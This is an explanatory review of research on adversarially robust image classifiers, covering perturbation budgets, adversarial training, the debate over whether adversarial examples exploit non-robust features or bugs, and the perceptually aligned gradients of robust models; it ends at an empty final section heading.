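# Human-Aligned and Model-Used Features: Do Robust Image Models See as People Do, and Should They?

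## What do "human-aligned", "model-used" and "robust" mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic operations. Training on labelled examples sets the adjustable numbers, called weights, in these operations. The network computes a score for each category from the pixels' colour values, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Researchers compare classifiers on shared collections of images. Work on robustness often uses MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten categories, such as cats and dogs) and ImageNet (photographs, usually in 1,000 categories).

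An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually imperceptibly to people, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, someone who knows a network's weights can compute a faint pattern and add it to a correctly classified photograph of a cat, so that the network classifies the new picture as "dog" while people still see a cat.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as one that measures how furry the image looks. A model-used feature is one that the model's prediction depends on, whether or not people can perceive it. A human-aligned feature is one that people also perceive and would use for the same judgement. Pointed ears may be both. But ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so, as Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or ears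 are "no more natural to a classifier" than any other equally predictive pattern. Some of those patterns are non-robust features, which means they predict the label, but a small change to the image can reverse their link to it.

### Norms, budgets and robust accuracy

A model is robust only relative to a set of changes it has to withstand, called the perturbation set and written Δ. In almost all of this research, Δ is a ball containing every change δ whose size is at most a budget ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, sets the budgets that most later papers use and measures size in two ways.

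The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single colour value moves. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to rise or fall by up to 8 levels at once.

The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10 its usual budget is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker can use the whole budget on a single value, moving it by half its range, or spread it evenly over the image, moving every value by a little over two levels. The two balls contain different images, and resistance to one kind of attack does not guarantee resistance to the other.

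Croce and colleagues explain that the field chose both budgets so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. This is a crude human prior, an assumption about which differences between images matter to people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch next to two altered copies at the same ℓ2 distance from it. One copy has a pineapple where the bird was, and the other has random noise that nobody would notice. The paper also proves that a distance measure that always ranked images by human category would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Pixel norms are used for convenience and work tolerably only while ε stays small.

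Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. For example, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack had an accuracy of 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

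To make such figures comparable, researchers now mostly report accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Two of the attacks follow the model's gradient with automatic step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and one uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier attacks failed. The variety matters because a single attack can fail badly on a model for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as zero gradients.

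Robustness by this test is a matter of degree. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them, at the 8/255 budget, classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so it still got roughly one image in four wrong under attack. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet at 4/255, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong robust models with accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images.

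### Adversarial training

Nearly all of these models come from adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put in its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y of an image x. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

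The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network against that attack. No one can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent.

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the photograph.
2. Calculate, for every colour value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss on the label "cat".
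3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the ball.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting picture, still with the label "cat".

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a search of seven steps of 2 levels each, within a budget of 8. Each weight update therefore needs seven extra gradient calculations, which is one reason robust models take a lot of computation to train. Training with a single-step search did not work at that budget. The network learned to handle the narrow set of pictures that one step produces but had no resistance to the longer search.

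The evidence that seven steps come near the true worst case is experimental, and there is no proof. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that a gradient-based attacker is unlikely to do much better. Their wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

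### Input gradients and representation matching

Step 2 of the search computes the input gradient, the derivative of the model's loss or of one of its scores with respect to each colour value. The gradient has the same shape as the image, so it can be displayed as a picture whose strongest points mark the pixels where a small change would affect that loss or score most. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed gradients after only cutting off extreme values and rescaling the rest. Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned when people recognise parts of the relevant object in such a picture.

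An input gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to one image. If the score for "cat" is already as high as it can go, the gradient at the ears may be close to zero even though erasing the ears would change the answer. To study larger changes, Tsipras and colleagues followed the gradient over many steps, allowing a much larger total change than in training, until the picture changed visibly. The resulting images show which visible changes a model's output responds to.

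Representation matching asks the reverse: what can change in an image while the inside of the model stays the same? A network processes an image in successive layers, and the numbers that a layer produces are its activations. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, write R(x) for the activations of the last layer before the scores. They take a target image x₂ and a starting image x₁, which may be an unrelated photograph or plain noise, and search for the change δ that minimises

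‖ R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂) ‖₂

The search again follows gradients back to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. If it succeeds, the resulting image produces nearly the same activations as the target, and people can judge whether it resembles the target. The idea predates the work on robustness. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used it in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* to find out how much of an image can be reconstructed from its encoding.

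In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) start from white noise, which does not favour any object, and adjust it over 24,000 steps to match a model's activations for a target image. They keep a result only if it passes two checks. Its activations must match the target's better than those of a million randomly chosen pairs of training images match each other, on each of three measures, and the model must give both images the same label. They call an image that passes both checks a model metamer. Because each layer works only on the output of the layer before, a match at one layer carries through to all the later ones, including the scores.

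Feather and colleagues also leave out a term, common in visualisation methods, that favours smooth, natural-looking pictures. The term makes the results easier to recognise, but it comes from the researcher and can hide how far the model's own requirements are from anything a person would recognise.

### Too sensitive and too invariant

The cat that becomes a "dog" is a case of excessive sensitivity, where the model's output changes with something that people ignore. A model can also make the opposite error, giving the same output when people see a different thing. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a network that can run backwards, from activations to image, and separated the activations that determine the label from the rest. Then they combined the label activations of one image with the remaining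 activations of another. The results looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 ImageNet categories as the first. They found the same failure in a standard network by altering one image until its final scores matched those of another.

Tramèr and colleagues define both errors for changes to an image within a budget ε. A sensitivity-based adversarial example changes the model's label and is assumed to leave the human label unchanged. An invariance-based one changes the human label but not the model's. For example, changing only 20 pixels of a handwritten "3" makes people see a "5", while overly invariant models still label it "3".

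Adversarial training directly targets only excessive sensitivity. It trains the model on altered images with their original labels and penalises changes in its output. It does not reward the model for changing its output when a small alteration produces a different object. If the allowed alterations are large enough to produce such images, training gives them the wrong label and teaches the model to ignore the difference.

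Tramèr and colleagues tested classifiers on MNIST digits that had been altered enough to change human judges' answers. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), an ordinary network agreed with the judges' new answer on 33% of these digits, while a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. Another model was mathematically proven to have at least 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.4, but it matched people on only 12% of 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand within that budget. The proof was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original labels. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reports that robust classifiers are more vulnerable than undefended ones to these invariance-based attacks.

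These results may not apply to photographs. A budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255, and at the time researchers could train models to withstand changes that large only on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off in photographs once models resist larger changes, but they demonstrate it only for digits.

Engstrom and colleagues, however, find that it is hard to match a target's activations in a robust model without also making the image resemble the target, whereas it is easy in an ordinary model. Tramèr and colleagues see no contradiction, since their attacks concern the final label and change the image only within a small limit, while representation matching concerns an inner layer and may change the image freely. Adversarial training may therefore reduce some excessive invariance as a side effect, but its objective does not guarantee this, and only experiments with human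 observers can show how large the reduction is.

### Four questions in one

Whether robust image models see as people do can mean several things, and the evidence that bears on one may be silent on another.

- Do the model's input gradients and generated images look meaningful to people?
- Does the model judge images as people do?
- Are explanations of the model faithful, that is, do they report what its output depends on?
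- Ought the model to resemble people at all?

Tsipras and colleagues give a reason to expect robust models to be more human-like: people are unaffected by the changes in Δ, and training makes the model unaffected by them too, so the two share more invariances. Engstrom and colleagues therefore treat the choice of Δ as a way to build a human prior into a model. This reasoning is sound for changes in Δ, but it doesn't establish how the model responds to other differences between images. A model could produce recognisable gradients and still put the boundary between cat and dog where no person would. Reznik and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating robustness and human alignment as distinct properties.

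A faithful explanation of an ordinary network may look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a method that imposes human priors on an explanation, such as a preference for smooth pictures, hides features that the model uses to predict. They infer that explanations can be both readable and faithful only if the model itself is trained differently.

Whether to make that change depends on the classifier's purpose as well as on the facts. A pattern that people can't see may still predict the label correctly on new images, and a model that gives it up usually loses accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bunzel puts the average loss on unaltered images at 7.6 percentage points, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The benefit to users depends on whether the classifier faces attackers and whether anyone has to understand its decisions.

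## Do image classifiers rely on features that people cannot see?

An invisible change to a photograph may alter a classifier's answer because training fitted that particular network's weights imperfectly, so its output changes even though nothing relevant to the label has. Researchers call this a bug. Alternatively, the network may have learned a pattern that does predict the label on new photographs, and the attacker has reversed that pattern. Better training might remove a bug without reducing accuracy, whereas giving up a predictive pattern usually reduces it. Ilyas and colleagues argued for the second explanation in 2019. Other researchers have since repeated, disputed and partly revised the team's two main experiments.

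### Usefulness with and without an attacker

The formal model covers two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and scales each feature f so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The usefulness of a feature is its average agreement with the label:

usefulness of f = the average over (x, y) of [ y · f(x) ]

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature ρ-useful if this average is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero. Robust usefulness lets an attacker first choose the worst permitted change to each image:

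robust usefulness of f = the average over (x, y) of [ the minimum over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

A feature is γ-robustly useful if this second average is at least γ. A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but robust usefulness below zero. A feature therefore still counts as robust if an attack weakens it without pushing its robust usefulness below zero.

A classifier in this model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training rewards it for using any useful feature, robust or not, whereas adversarial training penalizes it for relying on features that a perturbation in Δ can reverse. Human perception affects the definitions only through the choice of Δ. People overlook changes within the usual budgets, so they usually overlook patterns that such changes can reverse.

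### Why high accuracy can rule out robustness

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the most accurate classifier must use non-robust features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input value, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d values comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is tiny.

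With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak value matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. By the formula above, the usefulness of x₁ is 0.90 and that of the rescaled average is 0.95.

If an attacker can move every value by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, the robust usefulness of x₁ is still 0.84. But shifting each weak value by 0.06 against the label gives it a mean of −0.03y, the mean it has in the other class. The robust usefulness of the average is −0.95, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the average falls from over 99% to under 1%.

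A classifier might combine x₁ and the weak values more cleverly, but Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all of them. Call the classes cat (+1) and dog (−1), and let the attacker shift only the weak values. An attacked cat then has the weak values of a dog, while its x₁ still indicates "cat" 95% of the time. An unaltered dog whose x₁ happens to be wrong looks exactly the same, and 5% of dogs are like that. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers "cat" to inputs of this kind. Let b be the probability that it answers "cat" when x₁ and the weak values both indicate "dog". Then:

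error on unaltered dogs = 0.05a + 0.95b

accuracy on attacked cats = 0.95a + 0.05b

The second quantity is at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the first. The same bound holds with cats and dogs exchanged, so accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the error rate on unaltered inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The classifier that reads only x₁ reaches the limit, with 95% accuracy on both unaltered and attacked inputs. For any p, the factor is p/(1 − p).

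More training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it lies in the distribution itself. Photographs may not resemble this distribution, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe a different artificial problem in which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training fails to find it. Tsipras and colleagues found some support for the conflict in handwritten digits, using simple linear classifiers trained to tell 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave such pixels none. An ordinary classifier trained only on the well-correlated pixels was fairly robust, and adding the weaker pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

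### Filtering the training data through a robust model

Because nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter, reasoning that it depends mainly on robust features. They built a "robustified" CIFAR-10 training set as follows.

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x, and draw a second training image at random, whatever its class.
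3. Alter the second image by representation matching, over 1,000 steps, until the robust network's activations for it nearly equal those for x.
4. Store the result with the label of x.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, with no attacker.

Any pattern that the robust network ignores should come from the random starting image, and so should have no link to the stored label, assuming that the matching in step 3 leaves such patterns alone. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They tested every network on normal CIFAR-10 test images.

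| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that changing only the data can make ordinary training produce a partly robust network. The result also held when the new network had a different design from the filter, so the images do not simply encode the filter's weights. In the control, the images still looked mostly like the random pictures they started from, so their labels seemed wrong to people, but ordinary training on them gave 87.7% accuracy.

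The robustness is much weaker than adversarial training gives, and it was lower still in later tests at larger budgets. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found 42.2% at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

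To find the reason, Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the robustified images as the filter for another round. The new images resembled their random starting pictures, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again from data meant to contain none. The researchers argue that a training set does not fix which features a network learns, because robust features can themselves contain useful non-robust ones. This evidence suggests that the filter reduces the influence of non-robust features without removing them from the data.

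### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough for accurate classification. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used it to relabel the training set.

1. Take a training image and choose a target class other than by looking at the image's content.
2. Run a 100-step attack, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, that makes the network classify the image as the target.
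3. Store the altered image with the target as its label.
4. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

They made two versions. In the first, the target class is random. In the second, it is always the next class in the dataset's list, so every bird is labeled "cat" and every deer is labeled "dog". To people, both sets look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

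Networks trained on them reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets, against 95.3% for the original data and 10% for guessing. On nine broad groups of ImageNet categories, the figures for random targets, fixed targets and original data were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%, respectively. The networks also reached 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed targets on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so reuse of the familiar test images doesn't explain the result.

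The fixed-target version is the stricter test. The visible content of the original image has no link to the label when targets are random, but it has a strong link to the wrong label when they are fixed. Only the small perturbation can then connect "cat" with real cats. A network that learned from visible content would label every test bird a cat and score close to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this by also scoring the network against shifted labels, which count "cat" as the right answer for a bird. Its answers matched the true labels on 43.7% of test images and the shifted labels on 16.2%. When they generated the perturbations with a robust network instead, the new network scored 5.8% on true labels and 65.5% on shifted ones. Apparently, these perturbations contained little that predicts the target class, and the new network learned from what people see.

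The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image designed to fool one network also fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

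### Leakage and the definition of a feature

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six invited comments on the paper. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, record that two initially sceptical commenters each re-implemented the relabelled experiments and reproduced the effect. No attempted replication failed, and the disagreement was about what the results mean.

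Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the relabelled images might contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Assigning new labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but each attack shifts the feature 0.1 towards its value for the new label. A network could learn from that small shift over thousands of images. To measure the effect, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features, which were taken from a linear model and are provably robust within an ℓ2 distance of 0.25.

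On the random-target set, a classifier limited to robust features reached 23.5% on real test images, a considerable part of the full network's 63.3%. This is a lower bound on leakage, since more complex robust features could leak more. On the fixed-target set, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team said they had designed the fixed-target set partly to exclude leakage. In that set, the robust features start out strongly linked to the wrong label, and a small change to the image can't reverse that link. The 63.3% figure therefore overstates the contribution of non-robust features, but this objection doesn't apply to the 43.7% figure for the fixed-target set.

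A second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), examined the definition of such features. For a linear feature, a weighted sum of pixels, robust usefulness is ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that grows with ε and is largest for patterns along which natural images vary little. Among the basic patterns that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, Goh found none that was clearly both useful and non-robust. Adding many weak, fragile patterns together produced one, much as in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues.

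However, a mixture of one robust, useful pattern and one fragile, useless pattern also meets the definition. It predicts the label and an attacker can reverse it, yet its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that the fixed-target experiment rules them out. An attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part, leaving the useful part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on real images.

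### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of non-robust features vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural images and differs only on other images. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features in this sense.

Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. The attack changes an image so that one network becomes more confident in the target class while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, become more confident in the true class. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, these images fooled the attacked network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7%. Images from an ordinary attack fooled the new network 82.5% of the time.

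Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. A network trained on ordinary attacks scored 33.2% on real test images, but one trained on the non-transferring attacks scored 2.8%. The second network had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, and it scored 70.8% when graded against those labels.

Bugs can also arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, added slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds perfectly even if an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9. A network trained on these images was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, shifting pixels by 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

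Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that bugs exist. They had argued that some adversarial examples reverse useful features, so fixing bugs will not end the vulnerability. They added that the non-transferring examples support their account of transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the images that fooled only one network. Both points are fair, but the paper's title suggests that no adversarial examples are bugs, and Nakkiran's results rule that out.

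Networks' preference for non-robust features over visible ones, which Ilyas and colleagues measured, depends on the attack. With ordinary attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's new network scored 23.7% on true labels and 40.4% on shifted ones, so in that setting it learned more from the visible content.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) suggests that the perturbations may not be needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He had it label the training images, kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, and trained a new network on these unaltered images with their wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set.

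In a stranger version, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concludes that a trained model's wrong labels contain information about that model, and that training a new network on them partly copies the original. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

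Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had already proposed that the new network copies the first model's features. A network trained on the relabelled set can recognise real cats only if the features it copies predict real cats. They also suggested how a network might learn from Wallace's mislabelled photographs. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, and a new network can learn the link between green and frogs. Nakkiran's images contradict the simplest version of the distillation account, because their labels also match the first model's answers, but training on them did not reproduce that model.

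The two experiments also assign wrong labels differently. Wallace's labels depend on how the half-trained network classifies each photograph, so visible content such as a green background can explain much of the learning. In the fixed-target set, the label depends only on the original class, and relying on visible content would lead to wrong answers. Wallace's finding shows that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of invisible features, but it does not provide another explanation for the 43.7%.

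### Are the features useful outside labelled training?

Li and colleagues argue that a pattern which helps only one kind of training is a shortcut and should not count as a real feature. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from images without labels:

- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image;
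- masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches;
- diffusion training, which teaches it to remove added noise.

They trained networks with all four methods on images filtered through a robust or an ordinary network, as in the robustified set and its control, and added a linear classifier on top. They then divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for images filtered through the robust network and 0.307 for those filtered through the ordinary one.

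The attacks were similarly specific. An attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas an attack on the classification objective reduced it to 0.8%.

The *Distill* exchange predates this objection but partly answers it. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some kinds of model learn. They also define usefulness by the link between a pattern and a label, and Li and colleagues confirm that this link exists when training uses labels. Training without labels does little to make a model learn a faint pattern selected by a label-trained network, especially when the rest of the image shows something else.

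Still, the finding suggests that the patterns people cannot see depend on the training task, while those they can see are useful for several tasks. It also weakens the idea that non-robust features are in the data for any learner to find.

### How much of the vulnerability comes from features?

Crawford and colleagues devised a score to distinguish bugs from features. For each attacked network, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. The score is the change that the attack causes in the four networks' average output, divided by the typical difference in output between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the image had changed class, which indicates a shared feature, while a score near 0 indicates a bug specific to the attacked network.

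For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Nearly all successful attacks at the standard budget of 8/255 therefore changed features that the networks had in common, and bugs dominated only among the smallest changes.

Two further tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour shifts used in training to both kinds of adversarial example. Examples from an ordinary attack kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while those built to be bugs with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and mostly returned to the correct label. The researchers also trained networks with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work when slightly changed. This removed many of the bugs, but the change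 needed to alter shared features stayed at about 0.38 in ℓ2 norm, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelled experiments and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Sets made from bugs gave 11.3% and 7.8%. The measurement relies on the assumption that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same features, so a predictive pattern that only one network found would count as a bug. The researchers also expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum.

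Ordinary classifiers use patterns that people overlook and that predict the labels of new photographs. The fixed-target results are the best evidence for this. The title of the 2019 paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", is too broad, because some adversarial examples exploit bugs. Filtering data with a robust model also does not remove all non-robust features.

The experiments do not establish how much an ordinary network's accuracy on natural photographs depends on such patterns. The attack strengthens the patterns until the network is confident. In an unaltered photograph they are presumably weaker and appear alongside visible features that point to the same answer. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues still classified 90.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, about four percentage points fewer than the ordinary one. So most of these images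 can be classified without relying heavily on features that are non-robust at that perturbation budget, even if an ordinary network does rely on them.

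## What do the gradients and generated images of robust models look like?

If adversarial training makes a network depend less on patterns that people overlook, the pixels that most affect its output should be in parts of the image that people notice. Tsipras and colleagues inspected gradient maps by eye and found that those of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to make an ordinary network's gradients readable.

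Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers use "perceptually aligned gradients" for two observations. One is that a single gradient map highlights relevant parts of an image, and the other is that following the gradient for many steps produces a recognisable picture. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

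### Following the gradient

Tsipras and colleagues also changed images by following the loss gradient over many steps. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, they trained a robust network with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and generated images with a budget of 40. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size 1 moves each value by less than one level out of 255, and a change of size 40 by about 26 levels. With an ordinary network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original. With the robust network, features of another category appeared, and people could often take the result for a member of that category. Training against invisible changes had therefore also changed how the network responded to very visible ones.

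Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate images from scratch. For each category, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of its training images and drew a random starting image from it. They then changed that image by gradient descent to lower the loss for the category, within an ℓ2 limit. With small additions, the same method filled in missing regions, made sketches into realistic pictures and changed horses into zebras.

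Santurkar and colleagues scored the generated ImageNet pictures in two ways. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many categories. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 331.9 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the activations that generated and real pictures cause in a separate network, and lower is better. The robust classifier did much worse on this measure, with 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. They offer a good explanation for the mismatch between the two scores. Their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer between networks, so they are likely to get confident labels whether or not they look real. The Inception Score is therefore weak evidence of realism in this case.

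An ordinary classifier does far worse still. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) reports an FID of 237.53 for images from an ordinary model and 81.2 for those from an ℓ2-robust one. Classification accuracy apparently doesn't explain the difference, since the robust ImageNet network that Santurkar and colleagues used was only 45% accurate.

### Inverting, visualising and editing features

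Engstrom and colleagues applied representation matching to ResNet-50 networks, a common 50-layer design. Images made with the ordinary network usually still looked like the starting photograph, while those made with the robust network resembled the target regardless of the starting photograph. The robust network's images matched even targets that were structured random patterns or came from categories absent from its training data. Some features of the target appeared even when the allowed change was too small for a good match.

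In their next test, feature visualisation, they picked one activation, a single number from the last layer, and changed an image to make that number as large as possible. With the robust network, the same recognisable concept emerged whether they started from noise or from a photograph, and it also appeared in the test photographs that produced the highest activation. The ordinary network's activations were just as easy to raise, but the image often stayed close to its starting point or filled with abstract patterns.

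Researchers usually improve such pictures by randomly shifting and rotating the image during the search. Engstrom and colleagues tried this on another ordinary network, VGG16. The pictures became more attractive but remained much harder to identify than the ones the robust network produced without this technique.

To edit a photograph, they ran the same search but stopped as soon as the chosen activation exceeded all the others in the layer. This added stripes or red limbs to photographs and preserved the rest of the content. An ordinary network would presumably be little use for this, because even the full search on such a network seldom adds anything recognisable.

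### Randomised smoothing

All of these demonstrations used adversarial training, so the effect might have been a peculiarity of that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested a different route to robustness. Randomised smoothing takes a network f and replaces its scores with their average over many noisy copies of the image:

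smoothed score at x = the average over z of f(x + z), where z is normal noise with standard deviation σ

The average changes slowly as x changes. If the top category leads by enough, the answer provably stays the same everywhere within some ℓ2 distance of x. In their main experiments, Kaur and colleagues trained the underlying network on images with random noise and no attacker.

They smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and changed images by up to an ℓ2 distance of 40 to raise the score of a chosen category. The smoothed network's score is an average over random noise that can't be computed exactly, so they estimated its gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The ordinary network again produced a grainy version of the starting image. The smoothed network produced images that resembled the chosen category, as did an adversarially trained network.

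The resemblance was often local. For instance, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. With more noise (σ = 1.00), the search tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object over the image. Kaur and colleagues raised the category's raw score because this gave more convincing pictures than lowering the usual loss. How good a picture looks therefore depends on the search as well as the network.

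Srinivas and colleagues later found recognisable gradients in networks trained with a third method, which penalises large input gradients directly. The effect evidently does not require adversarial training.

### Who decides what counts as aligned?

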